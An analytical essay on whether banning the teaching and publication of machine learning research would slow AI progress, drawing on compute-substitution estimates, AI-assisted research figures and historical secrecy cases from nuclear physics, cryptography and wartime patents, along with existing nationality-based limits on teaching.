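*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity at the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses changes in their mix of computing power and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of 2 means that a company uses 2% more computing per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing. The paper's estimate is 2.58, which would make computing power a very good substitute for staff.

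They then assumed that research progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, since researchers may need larger experiments to test ideas for the largest models as those models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra experiments could not replace researchers.

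The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but if the ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong, especially the second.

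The higher estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing. The paper describes these results as similar to the main ones, but an elasticity below 1, unlike one above 1, implies a limit on what a company can achieve by adding chips without adding people.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an estimate from outside AI, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI had used this figure as a guide. At that value, the equal-weights formula limits output to about 2.5 times today's level with half the researchers and unlimited computing power.

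Forethought thinks the elasticity for AI research is higher, most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the same ceiling would be roughly 15 times today's output. One reason for the higher estimate is that firms get better at using an unusual mix of inputs after they have had time to reorganise. Another is that AI researchers can often test an idea at small scale, which a washing machine factory cannot do.

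Forethought examined what would happen if AI researchers became plentiful while the supply of chips stayed fixed. A ban would instead make researchers scarce while chips remained available. The formula treats the two cases alike, but they may differ in practice. A laboratory with many clever researchers can make up for having few chips by planning its experiments more carefully, while one with many chips and few researchers may just run more bad experiments.

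Forethought also raises a good objection to Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it doesn't seem to have.

Tadepalli's model of AI research uses a central elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He took the central value from an Epoch AI model of the economy, so it isn't a separate measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess, but mainly because estimates from other industries fall there.

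The equal weights in the formula are another simplification. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing accounts for 59% to 75% of frontier companies' research spending. If computing had a weight of two-thirds and the elasticity were 1, halving the number of researchers would reduce output by 21% instead of 29%. Earlier work by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, also supports a higher weight. It examined two computer vision tasks and found that AI research depends on capital notably more than traditional research does.

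### Ideas and scale

Rich Sutton's well-known 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" suggests that ideas matter less to AI progress than researchers tend to think. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts his argument that researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their systems by hand, but breakthroughs more often came from simple methods that could use a lot of computing power. Somebody still had to find those methods, so the effect of a ban depends on how many such discoveries progress requires.

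*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress requires very few innovations. The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components cut this computation by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but a model with all the components was only 7.9 times as efficient.

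Two changes made a much larger difference: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 88% of the gains up to 2023 that the researchers could reconstruct, though this figure is also extrapolated from small models.

Both changes become more valuable as training runs grow. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers set higher performance targets. They estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 computing levels. A few people invented the transformer, and companies then got more out of it every year by buying more chips. The researchers therefore suggest that growth in computing power may explain more of the measured progress than a steady flow of new discoveries.

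If that is right, a ban would slow AI less than one would expect from the number of lost researchers, because the transformer has already been published. Companies would continue to benefit from published ideas as long as they could keep building larger data centres. But if a ban prevented the next idea as important as the transformer, it would prevent a lot of progress, and it is not clear that any amount of extra computing power would make up for it.

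People have usually needed little computing power to find new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how much computing power the original experiments used for each innovation.

The experiments in the transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. MIRI's treaty would let anyone own sixteen H100s without monitoring, and these could do the same computation in about 42 minutes at full speed. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 innovations. A limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half.

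Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check the results without training a model. Some still required many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that limits on computing would not slow algorithmic progress much unless governments combined them with other measures, such as laws. His figures give some support to restricting research directly, because if researchers with a few chips could make half of these discoveries, skilled people were probably scarcer than chips in those cases.

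However, the figures leave out a lot of computing. They cover only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and anything that companies kept secret. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, the typical such innovation would need $10^{24}$ FLOP, the treaty's upper limit for a single training run.

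A crux in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, a few good researchers with modest hardware could continue to make major advances, and a ban would have to reach them. If they don't, the companies with the most chips would control most of the progress, and governments could slow it by restricting data centres.

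Chips also can't replace ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer relies on residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and that this part of its design drew heavily on computer vision research. OpenAI's researchers often draw on academic work. A publication ban would cut companies off from such research, and doubling their number of chips would not restore it.

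### AI systems as researchers

Chips can also run AI systems that do research. Most of the evidence about how much these systems contribute comes from the companies that sell them. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the figures:

- In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.
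- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time. Models released in 2025 had done so 50% of the time.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

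These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast research is moving. More code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, modeled this in *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, where eight times as much code corresponds to researchers being only about 2.8 times as productive. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold, while a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made software developers less productive.

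AI's effect on a ban depends on whether it helps researchers or replaces them. Suppose AI makes every researcher 2.8 times as productive. A ban that removed half of them would still halve the field's output compared with what all of them could have done with the same tools. But the remaining half would do 1.4 times as much as the whole field did before it had AI. If 5% of researchers left each year and none joined, the 2.8-fold gain would offset about 20 years of losses.

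An AI system that could do research without people would weaken the ban further. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so the human tasks become a bottleneck as AI speeds up the rest.

Under his formula, a ban on training people would work fairly well until AI could do most of the research, and then lose its effect quite suddenly. Suppose AI systems supply nine times as much research labour as people do, and the elasticity is 0.61, his central value. If AI can do half of the tasks, losing half the human researchers reduces output by 44%. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same loss reduces output by only 8%.

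Nobody has a full list of these tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but according to Tadepalli it has published only totals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper, proposes regular staff surveys with questions such as whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and notes that Anthropic has already asked its staff a similar question about Claude Opus 4.5. If companies gave junior work to AI, they would need fewer newly trained people, which would make a teaching ban less effective. They would also train fewer people who could later become senior researchers.

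The first research tasks that AI can take over may not be the most important ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easier gains are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. By contrast, in the reconstruction of progress up to 2023, a new architecture produced most of the gains. AI might therefore speed up many small improvements while people remain essential for the few large ones.

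The most serious problem for supporters of a ban would be AI systems that improve themselves fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what this would take, using Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. On their figures, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point, and efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. Each additional point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to continue.

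They then compare this with Anthropic, whose models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If staff became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9% to their productivity. The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true contribution was probably even smaller. But they think it has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

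Tadepalli's results are closer to the borderline. In his central estimate, doubling all past research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed to sustain the process. When he varied the uncertain inputs, progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability that progress will accelerate, because the data are too poor to estimate one.

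His model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even if AI did all the thinking. The model also assumes that the number of human researchers stays constant. With fewer researchers, the acceleration would start later but would still require the same conditions. A ban on newcomers could then delay the acceleration, but could not prevent AI systems from taking over the research.

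### AI tutors and in-house training

If classroom teaching were banned, students could still learn machine learning from chatbots, which can explain backpropagation, check a derivation or find the mistake in a training program. Lawmakers could order AI companies to make their chatbots refuse such requests, but this would also affect engineers who ask the same questions in ordinary jobs. Students could also use a model they had already downloaded, which no company could change.

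An AI tutor can probably replace a lecturer more easily than a doctoral supervisor. Books and lectures did not make up for the professors whom German mathematics students lost after 1933. A chatbot can explain why too large a step size makes training fail, but it is less clear whether it can teach a student to recognise a promising research problem or to give up on a bad one in time. If AI systems become good at making research decisions, they may also get better at teaching students to make them, but a company with such systems would need the student less.

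In-house training could preserve more of the tacit knowledge, because the companies employ many of the people who have it. The companies already hire scientists from other fields and teach them on the job. A physicist or statistician already knows the general mathematics and can learn the rest from colleagues.

A company that only wants to stay the same size could manage to train the recruits it needs. MIRI's treaty team estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If 5% leave each year, the companies need 250 recruits a year to replace them. If each recruit needs two years of close supervision from one experienced colleague, about a tenth of the staff would be supervising someone at any time.

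Growing by training alone would be much harder. To expand by 15% a year while losing 5% of their staff, the companies would need 1,000 recruits a year and would have 2,000 in training at once, or two for every five employees. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew faster than that between 2023 and 2025, doubling or tripling each year. Companies can grow that quickly only by hiring people who trained elsewhere, and tens of thousands of them would still be available in the first years of a teaching ban.

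A ban that covered only teaching might even help the largest companies, because they could afford to train their own recruits while start-ups and universities would lose their usual supply. The 2024 commenter's package would prevent this by closing the companies too. A narrow ban would allow staff to teach each other established methods but not frontier findings, which new researchers at these companies most need to learn.

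### Acting before AI can do the research

Supporters of a ban can accept much of this and conclude that governments should act soon. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to slow or stop advanced AI development. The calculation from Tadepalli's formula gives one reason to think so, because restricting the supply of people has a large effect while people still do half the tasks, but very little effect once AI does nearly all of them.

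Supporters would also have to extend the ban to research that AI systems do. A law against teaching or telling other people about machine learning would not obviously apply to a company whose AI systems read its internal reports, design experiments and pass the results to each other. MIRI's list of restricted research fits this case better, because it covers kinds of research regardless of who does them. Governments would still need to stop companies from using existing models for that research, which a limit on new training runs would not do. A model that writes ordinary software can also help design a better training method, so a workable rule would require some way to monitor how companies use their models.

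Even if it began early, a teaching ban would work too slowly to be enough on its own. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If 5% of researchers left each year, a ban that began today and stopped all newcomers would reduce their number by only about a tenth by the end of 2028. If current students could finish their doctorates first, the number of researchers would rise.

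## Whether the knowledge would spread anyway

A ban on teaching and publishing slows research only if people cannot easily get the knowledge some other way. They could use existing copies, learn from countries without a ban, hear it privately from colleagues, or work it out themselves. These four routes of *leakage* spread different layers of knowledge.

| Route | Machine learning methods | Frontier findings |
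|---|---|---|
| Existing copies | Very exposed, through textbooks, recorded lectures and downloaded code | Exposed only if someone published them before the ban |
| Countries outside the ban | Exposed as long as one large country teaches them | Exposed if researchers there make the same discoveries or publish them |
| Informal networks | Exposed, though the copies make this route less necessary | Very exposed if many people know the secret |
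| Independent rediscovery | Fairly easy for anyone who knows the general mathematics | Possible, but may take years |

The 2024 commenter accepted that old textbooks would keep circulating, so a broad ban could not remove the established methods within a generation. It is harder to judge whether a ban could stop frontier findings from spreading. Physicists, codebreakers and patent officials have all tried to keep such findings secret.

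### Szilard's campaign for silence

In January 1939, physicists in America learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause at least one more, the reaction would sustain itself and might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning how many neutrons each split released.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs the campaign from letters and interviews. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to follow the majority. Senior British physicists also backed the plan.

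Frédéric Joliot's team of three in Paris refused to join the pact because they doubted that every laboratory would keep to it, and because an American news release had wrongly suggested that someone else had already announced their discovery. On 22 April 1939, they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, though the true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

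Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on building a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Carbon absorbs very few, which makes it good for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. British and French researchers also lacked Fermi's figure and favoured heavy water, so the secrecy may have misdirected allies too.

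Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But later historians have argued that the cost of very pure graphite also deterred the Germans from using it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the historian Michael Dennis adds that Germany decided around October 1941 against a programme on the American scale. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone.

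Withholding an idea had less effect than withholding a difficult measurement, which may have misled Germany for the rest of the war. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June, two Berkeley physicists published evidence for the first step of this process without noticing its importance. In July, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described much the same route to a bomb without having seen Turner's paper, so the delay had gained about two months.

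Papers on fission appeared freely for about a year after the failed agreement of 1939, according to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In the summer of 1940, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send such papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. It succeeded partly because France was collapsing and physicists felt that they were almost at war.

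In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If one country's AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, other countries might similarly infer that it had a secret project. A public treaty would at least offer another explanation for the missing papers.

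### Designing a bomb from public sources

By the 1960s a great deal of nuclear physics was public. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country could design a bomb from published work alone, according to records released by the National Security Archive (2025).

Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined a year later. They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by looking surprised. After about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb in which explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction starts. One of them later recalled a senior weapons designer telling them that the bomb's explosion would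 have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment proves much. Censors have removed most of the official evaluation, but the surviving passages suggest that the physicists had little reason to trust their predicted yield. He suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. The physicists were also unusually able, in the top quarter of American physics PhDs by Livermore's estimate.

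Even if the design was sound, it cost less than the plutonium would have. Making the plutonium would have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them. Similarly, capable people can learn established machine learning methods from public sources, but they still need expensive chips to train a leading model, which is a reason to restrict chips rather than textbooks.

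### What written instructions leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that documents preserve only part of what weapons designers know, so if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

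Dennis gives several examples of people who had the documents and still struggled:

- Soviet scientists had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took about four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without it.
- Livermore's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion did not even knock down the tower holding the device.
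- Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this seems to have saved it little time.

These delays also had other causes. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry, and Livermore was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a weapons programme, but would make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

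The need for tacit knowledge may slow the spread of AI less than it slows the spread of nuclear weapons, because software can replace some of that knowledge. Dennis describes a similar change in biology. PCR, a technique for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Machine learning programmers can already run backpropagation or attention with a line or two of free code. Anyone who downloads a finished model gets the result of its training without needing the skill to repeat it.

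Training a new frontier model still takes skills that no software library contains. Closing the research groups would gradually destroy some of those skills, especially if the ban lasted decades. But any group that kept a few experienced people could pass the skills on, so the number of people who left would be a poor measure of how much skill had been lost.

### The secret discovery of public-key cryptography

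Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another for decrypting it.

A toy version of RSA, the best-known method, starts with two prime numbers, 3 and 11. The recipient publishes their product, 33, and the number 3.

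- To send the message 4, the sender calculates $4^3 = 64$ and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message.
- The recipient knows the two primes and can calculate $(3-1) \times (11-1) = 20$. The private key is 7, because $3 \times 7 = 21$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
- Dividing $31^7$ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical for anybody else to work out the private key. But the method fits on a page and relies on number theory that was already centuries old. Once somebody has had the idea, others need very little tacit knowledge to understand it.

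By 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had suggested that public-key encryption was possible, according to the US National Security Agency's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. *Non-secret encryption* recounts that Ellis could not find a way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and it was essentially RSA.

GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and RSA's inventors described their method the next year. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that GCHQ claimed priority only in December 1997.

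Outsiders therefore needed six or seven years to match Ellis's idea and less than four to match Cocks's method. They had no hint that anyone had succeeded, but they were free to work on the problem and publish their progress. A ban would take away that freedom, so rediscovery would probably take longer. Suppose 20 independent groups would need two years on average to rediscover a hidden idea. If each group has the same constant chance of success, two groups would need 20 years on average. The delay would be shorter if the best groups were the ones that carried on.

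Some cryptographic secrets lasted much longer. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently discovered it and published it around 1990. For much of that time, few people outside government studied how to break ciphers, which probably helps explain the 16-year delay.

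### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

As academic cryptography grew, the NSA worried that papers would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. Many researchers took part during the 1980s, and public research in cryptography kept growing.

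One case showed how easily such a system could leak. Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers and agreed to the NSA's request not to publish it. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group in 1989.

The risk of such a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, a secret known to 50 people has a 95% chance of staying secret that year. If 5,000 people know it, roughly MIRI's estimate of the top AI companies' technical staff, the chance is below 1%. Companies can reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but their own researchers then have fewer ideas to build on.

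### Secret patents in the Second World War

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured the effects of compulsory secrecy in the United States during the Second World War. The patent office ordered about 11,200 inventions kept secret, roughly one patent application in 25, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed them risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

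The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 might therefore have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, since officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy.

Among organisations and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three to four years after the original. It then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed inventions that built on these patents but did not cause the ideas to be permanently lost. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission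 to share secret work with other trusted firms.

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war. His estimates imply that if all of a company's wartime applications in a field became secret, it was about 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the early 1950s than if almost none had. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks many did change their research, because smaller companies reacted most and they are less likely than large ones to switch to trade secrets.

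The secrecy seems to have worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents didn't become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Du Pont's chemical catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the terms from secret chemical patents. This is good evidence that ordinary inventors didn't learn of the work, though spies could have obtained it without leaving a trace in books.

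A narrow ban on AI research might likewise push companies into other work, and some might not return after the ban ended. But Gross could not estimate the effect on American invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### How quickly rivals copy AI companies

AI companies already keep many of their findings secret. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

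Competitors have often caught up quickly even when a company kept its methods secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published a description of its method, along with the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it.

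Open-weight models such as R1 show roughly how long a company's lead lasts. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. Tuning for benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is, and part of the gap comes from differences in money and chips rather than knowledge.

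These figures do not show that secrecy has slowed AI progress. Competitors who stay one year behind are improving as fast as the leader. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer three months behind needs about 1.3 times as much computing power to match the leader, and one a year behind needs three times as much. A four-year lag, similar to the delay between Cocks and RSA, would raise that to 81 times. This would seriously disadvantage a group with few chips, but it would not slow the leader.

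### Discovery without a product to copy

Competitors can learn a lot from a released product even if its maker publishes nothing. Most clearly, they learn that the goal is achievable. The Livermore physicists listed this among their advantages over the wartime scientists, who had not known whether a bomb could work. OpenAI revealed more than that about o1. It published charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) and with more time to think, so other companies knew where to direct their computing power.

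Developers can also compare a product with their own, or distil it into a smaller model. They can do none of this with an invention nobody has seen. A team trying to make one has to choose among many plausible ideas, most of which will fail, and may abandon the right one after a disappointing experiment.

Suppose there are 50 plausible ideas, only one works, and a team needs a month to test each. On average, the team will find the one that works after about 25 months. If a competitor's product narrows the list to five, the average falls to three months. A breakthrough that nobody has made yet could take much longer, because the right idea may not be on the team's list.

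The three-month lag is poor evidence that a ban on frontier research would fail within months, because a secret group would have no new product to copy if all the leading companies stopped. But researchers would still know what they had learned from existing products, including that training models to reason works. And if one country outside the ban released a much better system, researchers everywhere would have something to copy again.

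### How long secrecy has worked

| Secret | How long outsiders took | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per split, 1939 | Weeks | One team refused to cooperate |
| Turner's route to plutonium, 1940 | About two months | German physicists were working on the same problem |
| Carbon measurement, 1940 | Germany never corrected its error during the war | The measurement was difficult |
| Public-key cryptography | Less than four years for a working method, six or seven for the idea | Outsiders had no hint but could research freely |
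| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Few outsiders studied the subject |
| OpenAI's o1 | About four months to match its performance | Competitors could see the product and had chips |

These cases are not a fair sample, because historians cannot study secrets that nobody has discovered, and people remember dramatic leaks better than secrets that were kept. Still, secrets lasted longest when few people knew them, outsiders could not see that anyone had succeeded, and few outsiders were working on the problem. AI currently meets none of these conditions well. Thousands of people work at the leading companies, their products are on sale, and tens of thousands of researchers elsewhere are looking for improvements.

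A narrow ban that covered all the leading AI countries could change that by closing the frontier projects and leaving fewer people to search. It could plausibly delay individual discoveries by several years. But MIRI's treaty is meant to last for decades if necessary, and the longest delay in the table is only 16 years. To delay discoveries for longer, governments would have to keep the number of people searching very low and limit the chips available to anyone who continued, and a publication ban in one country would do neither.

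## Existing limits on teaching and publishing, and what courts have allowed

Governments already refuse visas or university places to citizens of particular countries who want to study subjects that could help a foreign country build weapons. Everybody else can take the same courses. The United States has also tried to stop people from publishing weapon designs and encryption programs, with mixed results in court. A ban on machine learning papers and lectures would go further than any of these.

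### Teaching restricted by nationality

In December 2006, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions on Iran for continuing to enrich uranium. The resolution calls on states to "prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles for nuclear weapons (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006). This covers teaching by anyone on a state's territory and by its citizens abroad.

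The resolution does not list the disciplines. Its paragraph on teaching begins with "Calls upon", while its trade bans begin with "Decides", the Council's usual word for a binding duty. Each government therefore had to choose which courses to close to Iranians, and how strictly. The measure lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, though Russia and China say this was invalid.

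The Council was stricter with North Korea. In March 2016, Resolution 2270 required states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in subjects such as advanced physics, aerospace engineering, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". The last category could plausibly include a master's course in machine learning. But few North Koreans study abroad, so the rule can hardly affect the world's supply of AI researchers.

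The Netherlands applied the Iranian rule almost literally. From 2008, it barred Iranian citizens, including those who also held Dutch citizenship, from certain master's courses and nuclear sites unless a minister granted an exemption. A group of students and academics sued and won in the district court in 2010, the appeal court in 2011 and the Supreme Court in December 2012. The judges accepted that the state could try to keep nuclear knowledge from Iran's government, but found that the state had not justified treating all Iranians as a risk and that the UN resolution had left it free to choose a less discriminatory method.

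Since 2007, Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme has required many foreign postgraduates to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before studying subjects with military uses. The scheme has covered researchers since 2021. The subjects include artificial intelligence, computer science and mathematics at research level, so the scheme already restricts some of AI researchers' training. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The *Guardian* reported in 2023 that officials had refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 128 in 2020.

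The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have worked at, studied at or received money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", meaning its efforts to acquire foreign technology for its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt, as are people in fields that would not help the strategy. The proclamation has no end date and does not name the institutions or the fields.

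In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) assumed that the proclamation mainly covered 11 civilian universities on an American export control list. They also found that lists of military-civil fusion technologies were broad enough to include any field of science or engineering. On that basis, they estimated with little confidence that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering.

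| Measure | People restricted | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UN Resolution 1737 | Iranian citizens | Disciplines useful for sensitive nuclear work or nuclear missiles, not listed |
| UN Resolution 2270 | North Korean citizens | The same, with examples that include some computer science |
| Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Foreign postgraduates and researchers who fail screening, with many countries exempt | Many sciences, including AI and mathematics |
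| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to certain institutions | Fields useful to China's armed forces, not listed |

All four measures apply only to people of certain nationalities, so none closes a subject to everyone. The countries that impose these measures want to keep a rival from gaining on them, but want their own students to keep learning the subjects. A law meant to slow AI everywhere would have to stop those students too.

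Nationality rules are also easier to defend in American courts, because judges rarely overrule the government on who may enter the country. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court let officials refuse a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, whom American professors had invited to speak. The Court acknowledged that the professors had a free-speech interest in hearing him under the First Amendment, but held that the government needed only a legitimate reason to refuse the visa.

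### Where excluded students go

Many of the students affected by Proclamation 10043 had good alternatives to studying in the United States. In 2019, 8,779 graduates of the 11 universities went abroad to study. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that 2,847 of them went to the United States, so about two-thirds were already choosing other countries.

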